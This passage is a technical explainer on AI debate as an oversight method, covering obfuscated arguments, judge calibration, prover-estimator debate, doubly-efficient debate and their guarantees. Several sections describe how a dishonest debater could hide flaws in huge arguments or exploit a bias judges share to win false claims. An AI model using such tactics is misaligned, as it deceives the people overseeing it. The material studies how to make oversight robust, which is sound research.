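None of these studies planted a flaw that the debaters could not locate. In the COVID-19 debates, the honest side had sources to cite, and in Carro and colleagues' debates it could point to a documented fact. The two studies of JEV did not involve debates. Carro and colleagues add that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so their results concern average performance and not performance on the worst claims a dishonest debater could find. The AUROC for obfuscated arguments is therefore unknown and cannot be estimated from these studies.

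The earlier example with one false leaf in 1,024 suggests that the judge will be equally confident in honest and obfuscated arguments if they look the same and its checks find no fault in either. The AUROC among these arguments is then 0.5, and no confidence cut-off can separate the honest ones from the obfuscated ones.

A judge who knows the true catch rate and leaves all these arguments undecided has an AUROC of 0.5. So does a judge who greatly overestimates the catch rate and accepts them all, but only the first judge is safe. The AUROC could also fall below 0.5 if dishonest debaters learned to make obfuscated arguments look better than honest ones.

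A judge can do well on ordinary debates and still be confidently wrong about obfuscated arguments, because a few of them barely change the overall figures. Suppose the calibrated judge with 100 verdicts also accepts five obfuscated arguments at 90% confidence. Its AUROC falls only from 0.72 to 0.65, which still looks useful. But with the 80% cut-off, the accepted errors rise from 4 in 40 to 9 in 45, so the error rate among accepted verdicts doubles from 10% to 20%. To detect this, an experimenter would have to plant such flaws and calculate the judge's calibration and AUROC separately for those debates, together with honest arguments of the same length and form.

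## What it means for debate to work with high probability

Many theorems about debate allow for some failures and promise only that the right side wins with high probability. The probability can come from three sources:

- the protocol's own random choices, such as which subclaim to examine
- the draw of the question, if the guarantee concerns questions picked at random from some collection
- the judge's errors

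A failure rate of 1% has different consequences depending on its source, above all for whether holding the debate again would help.

### Two protocols with the same average

Suppose a random-error protocol has a 1% chance of giving the wrong verdict on any question, while a blind-spot protocol always gives the wrong verdict on the same 1% of questions and the right one on all others. Someone who debates 10,000 randomly drawn questions once each should expect about 100 wrong verdicts from either protocol.

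Now suppose they hold ten independent debates on each question and accept an answer only if it wins more than five. With the random-error protocol, the right answer fails to win a majority only if at least five debates go wrong, which happens with a probability of about 1 in 41 million. With the blind-spot protocol, all ten debates on a bad question go wrong, so the failure rate stays at 1%.

Repeating the debate can even increase the average error. A protocol that is wrong 60% of the time on one question in 60 and never wrong on the others also has an average error of 1%, but taking the majority answer from ten debates raises that average, because the majority is wrong more than 60% of the time on the hard question.

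| Protocol | Failure rate with one debate | Failure rate with ten debates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 1% of the time on every question | 1% | About 1 in 41 million |
| Always wrong on 1% of questions | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong 60% of the time on one question in 60 | 1% | 1.4% |

Reruns of the blind-spot protocol always agree with each other, so agreement between repeated debates does not show that a verdict is right.

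A worst-case guarantee covers every question separately. If *r* stands for the protocol's random choices and δ for the permitted failure rate, it has the form:

for every question *x*, Pr over *r* [wrong verdict on *x*] ≤ δ

An average-case guarantee draws the question from a distribution μ as well:

Pr over *x* from μ and over *r* [wrong verdict on *x*] ≤ δ

With δ at 1%, only the random-error protocol meets the worst-case guarantee, but all three meet the average-case one.

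An average-case guarantee also depends on the mix of questions staying the same. Suppose the blind spot is all questions about drug interactions, which make up 1% of the questions in training. In a hospital where they make up 30%, the protocol fails 30% of the time, and someone who can choose the questions can make it fail every time. The random-error protocol would still fail 1% of the time in both cases.

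Still, there is an argument for expecting only average-case guarantees. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned than from raw computation. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, seems to solve a problem whose hardest cases are intractable, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. A debater with this kind of knowledge may be reliable on typical questions but fail on contrived ones.

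Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise wrote in their paper on prover-estimator debate that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Li and colleagues have since proved a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems, so an average-case analysis is unnecessary for at least that class.

Completeness and soundness can also be guarantees of different types. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) mentions self-proving models, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a verifier. Soundness for these models holds for every question, but completeness holds only on average over a distribution of questions. This combination is good wherever an undecided verdict is harmless.

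### When the judge is the source of error

Repeating a debate can correct a judge's errors only if the errors change from one debate to the next. If 75% of qualified raters would call a study flawed, a single rater may be in the other 25%, but asking more raters will reveal the majority view. Asking more raters won't correct errors that most of them share, like those in the detective study, and a debater can steer the debate towards those errors.

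Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper accounts for disagreement between raters by treating each human judgement as a random draw. It leaves open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions, and suggests two versions of this problem. In the first, the errors may fall on any limited set of questions, including the most damaging set. In the second, they fall on a set chosen at random. UK AISI's proposal to let Bob overrule the judge addresses the first version, which is harder.

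### Honesty against every opponent

A guarantee must also specify which opponents it covers. In game theory, a dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. If Alice's total in the prime-counting game is right, reporting every smaller count correctly is dominant, because she then wins whatever Bob does.

A Stackelberg equilibrium requires less. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses the best reply. The leader picks the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given that reply.

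The difference shows in a simple game where Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Bob wins if the choices match. If Alice has to commit first, Bob can always win by copying her. But neither heads nor tails wins against both of Alice's choices. Bob therefore has a Stackelberg guarantee, meaning that he has a winning reply to each of Alice's strategies, but not a dominant-strategy guarantee, which would require a single strategy that beats all of hers.

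Soundness in prover-estimator debate is a Stackelberg guarantee with Alice as leader, meaning that her strategy is fixed before Bob's is chosen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that their proof needs this order because it constructs Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself. Completeness doesn't have this restriction, since an honest Alice can do well against any Bob, however much computation he has.

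This matters in training, where both debaters keep changing. If honesty is dominant, an honest Bob can still counter Alice however she changes. Under a Stackelberg guarantee, a Bob who could counter an earlier Alice may fail against the current one, so training has to keep adapting him to her. Li and colleagues, whose protocol makes honesty dominant for both debaters, expect dominance to make training much more stable and tractable.

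Guarantees also differ in how much computation the dishonest side can use. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, and they propose protocols in which a judge questions a single system. Some of these protocols have statistical soundness, which holds even if the system has unlimited computation, while others have only computational soundness, which holds against dishonest systems limited to polynomial time.

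Several of these protocols require a robust conclusion, meaning one that stays the same if a share ε of the human judgements behind it change. Such a conclusion can be false only if more than that share of the judgements are wrong. If ε is 1%, about 460 random checks would miss every wrong judgement less than 1% of the time. This chance of error comes entirely from the judge's random choices, and more checks reduce it further.

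### Doubly-efficient debate and its price

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced debate protocols which guarantee that, on every question they cover, an honest debater with limited computation is likely to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing time. They call this doubly-efficient debate, because the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. If checking an answer takes *T* steps, honest play takes roughly *T* log *T* steps, and the number of human judgements does not grow with *T*.

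If human judgements never vary, the basic protocol is enough for the honest side to always win. Bob can check every step Alice has written out, so he does not have to guess where the flaw is, and Alice cannot obfuscate.

Varying judgements require a more elaborate protocol. Suppose Alice is following a plan for reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she has to decide whether one study is too flawed to include. The debate proceeds as follows:

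1. Alice states the probability that a rater would call the study flawed, say 0.75.
2. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, without being able to see the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is uniformly random if either debater chose at random.
3. The result is below 0.75, so Alice records the study as flawed and continues with the plan.
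4. If Bob thinks that 0.75 is wrong, he stops the debate there. The judge then asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins only if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 0.75.

This protocol accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. These limits look weak partly because the plan itself only has to reach the right answer two thirds of the time. The failures come from random numbers and samples of raters that are drawn anew for each debate, so repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes an error less likely. If the honest side wins each debate with probability 3/5, it wins a majority of eleven debates about 75% of the time, and a majority of about 130 debates 99% of the time.

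Honesty can win at least 60% of the time against every opponent and still not be dominant, strictly speaking, because a lie might win more often against a careless opponent.

The protocol with varying judgements also requires that its result not be too sensitive to them. If the probability behind every judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K* times that amount. Without this limit, Alice could misstate a thousand probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point each, too little for the judge to notice, and change the result completely. The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K*, so the method saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

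A constant number of samples can still be large, even when *K* is small. With *K* equal to 1, the published protocol requires Alice's probability to be within about 1/600 of the raters' share, and the judge needs about 20 million samples to check one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues seem to have chosen these numbers to simplify the proof, and their computer-checked proof uses different ones. A practical version of the protocol would need far fewer samples.

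The main drawback is that somebody must be able to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in the later paper that a debater who wrote software would have to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. The model's reasoning might be short, but a version that people could check might be about as long as the data.

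If every claim rests on 99 subclaims and there are five levels of splitting, the resulting tree has about 9.5 billion leaves. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would reduce the questions put to the human judge to one, but the debaters would still have to work through the whole tree.

### Learning the right answers from verdicts

A proof that honest debaters win does not show that training will produce them. To play well, debaters must know or predict how the judge will rule. Lechner and colleagues study whether debaters can learn this from the judge's verdicts.

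In this model, questions arrive one at a time. A debater called the Proposer answers yes or no, then exchanges a fixed number of arguments with a second debater, the Responder. The judge rules on which answer the exchange supports. The true answer is the one that a perfect Proposer could get from this judge whatever the Responder said, and nobody reveals it. The debaters know only that the judge belongs to a certain class of possible judges. They make a mistake whenever the Proposer's answer differs from the true one, and they count as able to learn if their total number of mistakes has a finite limit.

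The main result is for debaters who cooperate to learn and do not choose at random. It depends on a number called the debate learning dimension, which Lechner and colleagues define using a tree of possible runs. At each point in the tree, the debaters choose an answer and an exchange of arguments, and an adversary chooses the verdict and the next question. The adversary's verdicts must be consistent with at least one possible judge. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force. The debaters can learn if and only if this number is finite, in which case it is the lowest limit on mistakes they can guarantee.

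In a small example based on one of the paper's constructions, there is a single question and 20 possible arguments. One possible judge always rules "no". Each of 20 others rules "yes" if either debater uses a particular argument, a different one for each judge, and "no" otherwise. Cooperating debaters can try two new arguments per round, so they learn the right answer within ten rounds. If they alternate between suggesting "yes" and "no" until then, they make at most five mistakes, and the dimension is five.

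The result assumes that every verdict is correct. Suppose instead that up to three of the "yes" verdicts in the example may wrongly be "no". The debaters then have to try each argument four times, which takes up to 40 rounds and may lead to 20 mistakes instead of five. In general, Lechner and colleagues prove that *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times the dimension. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, *k* wrong answers add little more than *k* mistakes in the long run.

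They also show that opposed debaters can fail where cooperating ones succeed. In their example, the verdict on one question reveals its true answer whatever the debaters argue, so cooperating debaters get it wrong at most once. A Proposer who only tries to limit worst-case losses may guess at random on that question forever and be wrong half the time. It can't avoid losing half the rounds on some other questions, so guessing on this one doesn't make the worst case any worse. But a Proposer who remembered the verdict would meet the same standard and stop making mistakes. The example therefore shows that the standard is too weak to ensure learning, but it is poor evidence that opposed debaters would fail in practice.

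The main result makes no assumption about which questions arrive or in what order. But the judge keeps ruling on every question, so there is no separate period in which people use the finished system. The guarantee no longer holds if the judge stops ruling. In the example with 20 arguments, debaters who settled on "no" after four rounds could then be wrong every time.

A standard argument from learning theory turns the limit on mistakes into an average-case guarantee, but only if the questions in training and use come from the same distribution. If the system makes at most five mistakes in 500 rounds, a copy saved at a randomly chosen round has an expected error rate of at most 1% on new questions from that distribution.

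The table sets out what each guarantee covers.

| Guarantee | Chance over what | For which questions | Against which opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 theorem (Irving and colleagues) | None | Every question in PSPACE | Any, but the honest debater also needs unlimited computation |
| Doubly-efficient debate, unvarying judgements | None | Every question with a full argument that people could check | Any, even with unlimited computation |
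| Doubly-efficient debate, varying judgements | The protocol's random choices and the raters' variation | The same, if the result is not too sensitive to single judgements | Any, even with unlimited computation |
| Questioning a single system (Chen and colleagues), robust conclusions | The protocol's random choices | Every question with a robust conclusion | A lone cheater, with unlimited computation or only polynomial time, depending on the protocol |
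| Prover-estimator debate, soundness | The draw of the question and the protocol's random choices | An average over a fixed distribution | Any Alice of limited computation, but Bob must adapt to her |
| The protocol of Li and colleagues | Bob's random choices | Every question with a stable argument | Any |
| Learning from verdicts (Lechner and colleagues) | None | Any sequence, with a limit on total mistakes | None, since the debaters cooperate and the judge is never wrong |

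## A bound on average: prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument, so it cannot handle arguments too large to write. Prover-estimator debate goes back to splitting a claim into subclaims and following a single path. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice, the prover, decides which subclaim to debate next.

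The guarantee applies to the debaters' average payoff over many questions, not to the verdict on any single question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected their definition of stability and their main theorem in July 2026. The forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving describes the June 2025 version.

Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate the idea with a programmer who submits all the logic for a task in one giant function. A reviewer can be confident that it contains bugs without being able to find one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. Under the older rules the reviewer would lose because he cannot locate an error. In prover-estimator debate the reviewer can give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and the programmer has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong.

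### One round

Before the first round, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims. Both debaters know the rule for combining the answers, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are".
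3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims. With nine subclaims there are 2⁹, or 512, combinations.
4. A random draw selects one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a yes or no for the current claim. The protocol compares this result with the probability Bob gave the claim earlier.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round. Bob's probability for it follows from the ones he gave in step 3.

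The comparison in step 4 tests whether Bob is consistent. If he called a claim 90% likely but his probabilities for the subclaims make it only 40% likely, Alice can profit by saying that 90% was too high. Her payment is

weight × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

The result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

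When the debate reaches a leaf, the judge's ruling replaces the random draw. Alice has to supply the evidence for the leaf without seeing the rest of the debate, so she cannot adapt it to what has happened so far.

The weights grow by a factor of ρ at each level towards the leaf, where ρ is the greatest sensitivity to errors that the protocol tolerates. With ρ at 3 and three levels of splitting, the weights are 1/27, 1/9, 1/3 and, at the leaf, 1. Alice also earns an initial reward of 1/81 if her answer matches a random draw that comes out yes with the probability Bob first gave. If Bob starts by giving the correct answer with certainty, Alice always receives this reward when she is honest and never when she lies.

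### Why Bob does not need to find the flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which.

Bob says that the main claim is false and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Every random draw then contains one false subclaim, so the main claim always comes out false, as Bob said, and Alice gains nothing from the consistency check.

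She then has to pick a subclaim, to which Bob has in effect given a probability of 0.9. If the subclaims are leaves, she has these options:

| What Alice says about 0.9 | If the leaf is true (9 times in 10) | If the leaf is false (1 time in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Gains 0.1 | Loses 0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | Loses 0.1 | Gains 0.9 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *q* subclaims, Bob gives each a 1/*q* chance of being the false one, and the averages are still zero. The same strategy works over many rounds. In Barnes and Christiano's example with one false leaf among 1,024, Bob halves the probability of falsehood at each of the ten splits, so he gives whichever leaf Alice reaches a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. Alice also loses the initial reward, because Bob correctly said at the start that her answer was wrong.

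The averages would not be zero if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. She could pick the false leaf, say that 0.9 was too high and gain 0.9, far more than she would by being honest. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving answered that the protocol assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and computing power, such as copies of the same model. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or everything she has been given to read, Irving thinks she should not be able to hide things from him. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

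### Probabilities that Alice cannot fault

When there is a single hidden flaw, Bob can easily see what to say. In general, Alice's argument may have several flaws, and she may have partial clues to where they are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can still give probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth.

The definition of "indistinguishable from the truth" uses tests. A test is any calculation Alice could make from the subclaims, a set of answers to them and Bob's probabilities. Each test has two average results over many questions, one using the true answers and one using answers drawn at random from Bob's probabilities. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if the two averages differ by less than some small amount δ on every test.

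Bob can therefore pass without knowing the answers. If one in ten subclaims of a certain kind is false, and nothing Alice can calculate separates the false ones from the rest, then Bob passes every test by giving each a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice's payments are tests of this kind, so they come out almost the same as they would if the true answers had been drawn at random with Bob's probabilities. In that case, she could not gain on average by calling his probabilities too high or too low.

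To show that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use online gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate through a series of small corrections:

1. Start with a Bob who treats all combinations of answers as equally likely.
2. Look for a test on which his probabilities differ from the truth by at least δ.
3. Shift his probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, then adjust them so that they still add up to 1.
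4. Repeat until no such test remains.

For example, suppose Alice notices that subclaims about rare side effects are false more often than Bob's probabilities imply. This counts as a failed test, so the next correction lowers his probabilities for such subclaims. The proof shows that the process stops after at most 9 × 2^*q*/δ² corrections. The finished Bob is the list of corrections. To answer a question, he applies them in order, using Alice's abilities to calculate each test.

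Nobody can carry out this procedure in practice, because step 2 compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. Anyone who already had those answers would not need a debate. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but it gives no practical way to construct him.

### How an honest Alice gets paid

Bob may also lie. Suppose the right answer is yes, Alice says so, and Bob says the probability is 0. Alice then loses the initial reward of 1/81, so Bob gains if he can avoid giving her a reward later.

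Suppose that Alice's claim is true if most of its nine subclaims are, that six of them are true, and that each true subclaim splits into nine more in the same way. For the main claim to be judged false, at least two of the six true subclaims must be judged false. Bob can best spread this error by saying that exactly two of the six are false and that every pair is equally likely. He then gives each of the six a 2/3 probability of being true, which is too low by 1/3.

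Alice picks one of the six and says that Bob's probability is too low. If he lies in the same way again, his probabilities for the next subclaims are off by 1/9, and after a third lie, his probabilities for the leaves are off by 1/27. The errors shrink by a factor of 3 at each level, but the weights grow by the same factor.

| When Bob's lie comes out | Size of his error | Weight | Alice's gain |
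|---|---|---|---|
| He tells the truth at the first split | 1 | 1/27 | 1/27 |
| He tells the truth at the second split | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 |
| He tells the truth at the third split | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/27 |
| The judge rules on the leaf | 1/27 | 1 | 1/27 |

Alice gains 1/27 wherever Bob's lie is exposed, three times the 1/81 she lost because of it at the start. Bob would have done better to tell the truth and let her keep that amount.

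The argument depends on how slowly Bob's errors shrink, which the stability condition controls. In this example ρ is 3, because the probability that the conclusion changes is at most three times the largest error in a subclaim. For the two-thirds majorities discussed earlier, ρ approaches 4 only when there are many subclaims. The corrected definition requires this limit to hold for every claim the debate might visit and for any pattern of errors, including errors that occur together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory.

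### The two theorems

Theorem 6.1 of the July 2026 version contains both guarantees. It assumes the questions come from a fixed distribution and uses *d* for the number of levels of splitting.

The completeness part has two conditions, each of which may fail on a share γ of questions. Alice's argument must be stable, and she must be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the latter 𝒜-provability, where 𝒜 is the set of strategies available to Alice. On at least 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest Alice then has an average payoff of at least

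1/ρ^(*d*+1)

against any Bob, however much computation he has. The average here is only over the protocol's random draws. With ρ and *d* both at 3, it is 1/81, or about 0.012.

The soundness part needs neither stability nor 𝒜-provability. For every strategy Alice might adopt, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff over all questions to at most

(share of questions Alice answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

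The small number η allows for errors in Bob's probabilities, and a smaller η requires a larger Bob. If η is 1% of 1/81, an Alice who answers 90% of questions correctly can earn at most 0.91/81, while she could earn 1/81 by being honest.

Soundness here means that giving false answers lowers Alice's average payoff, whereas so far it has meant that a false claim does not win. Alice may still win a particular debate about a false claim, by luck or because Bob's probabilities are poor on that question.

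Theorem 6.2 describes where training should end up. It assumes that Alice commits to a strategy before Bob chooses his, and that each debater is within a small amount α of the best payoff available. If Alice's arguments are stable and she can answer her own subclaims on nearly all questions, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The designer chooses ε, and all the other allowances depend on it:

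- The stability condition may fail on at most ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions.
- Alice may be unable to answer her subclaims on at most the same share.
- η equals ε/ρ^(*d*+1).
- α is smaller than ε/ρ^(*d*+1).

The 5ε is the sum of these allowances, with one ε for each of the two kinds of exceptional question, one for Bob's imperfect probabilities, and one for each debater's imperfect choice of strategy.

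With ε at 0.01, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions. In the example with ρ and *d* at 3, however, each of the first two conditions may fail on only 1 question in 8,100. The allowance is this small because an honest Alice earns so little per question that losing a full point on one cancels what she earns on 81 others.

Like other theorems about debate, these assume that the judge is right about the leaves. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post argued that Alice can exploit a bias people share, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable, so that Bob loses whatever probability he gives. If he gives the true probability, the judge will contradict him at the leaf. If he predicts the biased ruling, his probabilities may no longer be consistent with each other, and Alice can use that against him. Irving agreed that this is a big issue.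 He explained that debate only speeds up a computation built from human judgements, so the result may be unsafe if those judgements are biased, even when the protocol works.

### How large Bob might have to be

Theorem 6.1 limits Bob's size to a constant times

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η²

where *n* is the length of the question in bits. Size means the number of elementary steps in his calculation, any of which may call on Alice's strategy. The factor 2^*q* appears three times because the number of corrections grows with 2^*q*, each correction adjusts 2^*q* probabilities, and Bob has to state a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations.

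In the example, *q* is 9, *d* is 3, ρ is 3 and ε is 0.01. Then η is 0.01/81, or about 0.000123, and the bound is

9 × 2²⁷ × *n* × 9/(0.000123)² ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ × *n*

before the unknown constant. It rises quickly if the requirements become stricter.

| Change to the example | Bound on Bob's size, before constants |
|---|---|
| None | 7 × 10¹⁷ × *n* |
| ε falls from 0.01 to 0.005 | 3 × 10¹⁸ × *n* |
| A tenth subclaim, with ρ still 3 | 6 × 10¹⁸ × *n* |
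| A fourth level of splitting | 1 × 10¹⁹ × *n* |
| ρ rises from 3 to 9 | 5 × 10²¹ × *n* |

The tree in the example has only 729 leaves, so a judge could check them all with far less effort than the bound allows Bob. Adding levels does not narrow this gap, because each new level multiplies the number of leaves by *q* and the bound by at least ρ², and here both are 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a saving over checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than *q*. With the accuracy that Theorem 6.2 requires, the bound can show such a saving only if ρ² is smaller than *q*. With 99 subclaims, 66 of them true, ρ² is about 15, so this condition is met. But 2^(3*q*) is then about 10⁸⁹, and the bound would not fall below the number of leaves until the argument had more than 120 levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by treating *q* as constant while *n* grows.

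The bound is still informative because the limit on Bob is the same no matter how long the subclaims would take to settle. Earlier recursive protocols set no such limit.

The bound is also only an upper limit, so a much smaller Bob may be enough. Against a single hidden flaw, he just has to divide 1 by *q*. But the theorem does not show that a Bob of practical size exists for the arguments a trained Alice would make, or that training would produce one.

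### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they describe as the first attempt to train language models with this protocol. They used questions about long passages and started both debaters from the same one-billion-parameter model. Larger commercial models judged the leaves by majority vote. The researchers trained Bob to give accurate probabilities, updating him in every iteration and Alice only in every fifth. This follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' recommendation that Bob adapt to Alice before she changes again.

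Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his Brier score kept fluctuating. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Bob gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every level, even though he could see the passage.

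Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the theory, but they argue, on weak evidence, that the failure is structural and not due to small models. The theorems assume an Alice who can split a claim sensibly and answer the parts. These models could not, so the experiment did not meet the theorems' conditions. Guan and Hou also note that they tested no arguments with hidden flaws. Their experiment does show that a reward scheme which favours honesty in theory may give weak debaters almost nothing to learn from.

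### True arguments that earn too little

A true argument can fail in this protocol if it is too sensitive to errors. In the same example, with three levels and ρ set at 3, suppose instead that all nine subclaims must hold at every split, and that Alice knows they are all true.

Bob again says that the main claim is false, so Alice loses the initial reward of 1/81. This time he needs only one false subclaim out of nine to make his story consistent, so he is wrong by 1/9 about each. If he keeps lying, his errors shrink to 1/81 and then 1/729, faster than the weights grow. At the leaf, Alice gains 1/729.

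Her total payoff is therefore 1/729, whereas the theorem would have guaranteed her 1/81 for a stable argument. Bob's best reply to this true argument is to claim that a single flaw is hidden somewhere among 729 leaves, which is also what an honest Bob says about an obfuscated argument. In both cases the judge will nearly always find that the leaf is true. Alice earns almost nothing for telling the truth, so training gives her little reason to make such arguments.

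Designers could protect her by raising ρ to 9, but her guaranteed payoff would then be 1/6,561, and the bound on Bob's size would be 6,561 times larger. The protocol would also lose its advantage over random checks, which would find a single false leaf once in 729 attempts.

Barnes objected, in a comment on the 2025 definition of stability, that conjunctive arguments, in which every step must hold, fall outside the protocol. She understood the definition to require that an error in the main claim be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should lead to 95% confidence in the main claim. No argument that needs every step could meet that condition.

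The corrected definition is less strict, because it lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level. It allows a conjunction of nine subclaims if ρ is at least 9. But for a conjunction ρ always equals the number of subclaims, so ρ^*d* equals the number of leaves and the protocol saves no work over checking every leaf. Barnes's objection therefore still holds for any conjunctive argument too long to check in full.

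Irving replied to Barnes that the protocol requires stability, compactness and 𝒜-provability. He stressed the last because stable arguments are easy to create without it. For example, one can rewrite a yes-or-no problem as a polynomial, an expression built from sums and products, and calculate its value at many points. These values provide plenty of supporting evidence, but Alice would have to know them, and she could not work them out for a hard problem. The reply does not answer Barnes's objection, because it adds a condition instead of removing one.

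### Independent evidence

Alice may be able to make a fragile argument more robust by supporting each step with several independent pieces of evidence and accepting the step if most of them hold. Suppose an argument has nine steps, all of which must be right, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The argument then has a 61% chance of failing. If each step instead rests on a majority of fifteen independent pieces of evidence, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, a step fails about once in 30,000 cases, and the chance that any of the nine fails is about 0.03%.

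John von Neumann used this method in the 1950s to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted it in the 2025 version of their paper to prove that an argument has a stable form if enough independent evidence supports its leaves. The amount of evidence needed multiplies at every level, so with fifteen copies at each of three levels, every original leaf would need 3,375 independent pieces. The July 2026 version still describes the method but no longer includes the theorem.

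Correlation between the pieces of evidence can remove the whole benefit. Suppose each step has its own dataset with a 10% chance of being faulty, and all fifteen pieces of evidence for that step come from it. The conclusion again has a 61% chance of failing.

The corrected definition of stability covers errors that occur together, so ρ is still 9 where the nine steps combine, however much evidence supports each step. Voting makes the argument stable only if the rules also stop Bob from claiming that the evidence might fail together. But if the evidence really might fail together, an honest Bob could not say so and would have to treat each step as almost certain. A false claim could then earn Alice a reward.

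Stability is otherwise needed only for completeness, but when an argument gets its stability from voting, soundness also depends on independence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this condition and add that their protocol does not check it, so someone has to establish independence by other means. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could accurately tell whether they are independent. This may be harder when Alice chooses the evidence, because if she is dishonest, she would look for pieces that share a fault the judge does not know about.

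## A bound for each question: sampling the subclaims that matter

Prover-estimator debate limits what a dishonest Alice can earn on average over many questions. A 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems but gives a guarantee for each question. If Alice's answer is false, each debate has a known minimum chance of exposing her, wherever the flaw lies and whether or not anyone can find it. The judge can therefore repeat the debate until an undetected lie is very unlikely.

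This removes one difficulty with obfuscated arguments. When nobody has found a flaw, the judge needs the catch rate to conclude anything, and usually has to guess it. Here the judge can calculate a minimum catch rate from the rules and the depth of Alice's argument.

### One round

Alice first answers the question yes or no. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. Both debaters have accepted a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote. If the rule does not lead from her answers to the conclusion she is defending, she loses.
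2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the result is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend the answer she gave for it.

At a leaf, the judge answers the question directly, and Alice wins if her answer is the same.

An honest Bob doesn't have to judge which of Alice's answers are wrong. He only has to understand how her subclaims support her claims, and a simple program with a source of random numbers could do his part. Someone still has to check each split of a claim into subclaims. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily see whether correct answers to the subclaims would settle the claim, and a debater who proposes a split that fails this check loses.

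### Fractional block sensitivity

Suppose a claim is true if most of its nine subclaims are, and Alice says that six are true. Call a set of subclaims sensitive if reversing her answers on the whole set would reverse her conclusion. She needs five true subclaims, so no single subclaim is sensitive, but any two of the six she called true form a sensitive set.

Fractional block sensitivity measures how thinly Alice could spread errors over her subclaims and still have a false conclusion. It is the solution to a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints that are also sums. Give each sensitive set *B* a weight *w*, then

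maximise the sum of all *w*(*B*), with every *w*(*B*) ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim, the weights of the sets that contain it adding up to at most 1.

The example has 15 pairs, and each of the six subclaims belongs to five of them. Each pair can therefore have a weight of 1/5, for a total of 3. Giving weight to larger sensitive sets would not raise the total.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, that approaches the same number from the other side. The dual gives a weight *t* to each subclaim instead of each set:

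minimise the sum of all *t*(*i*), with every *t*(*i*) ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive set, the weights of its members adding up to at least 1.

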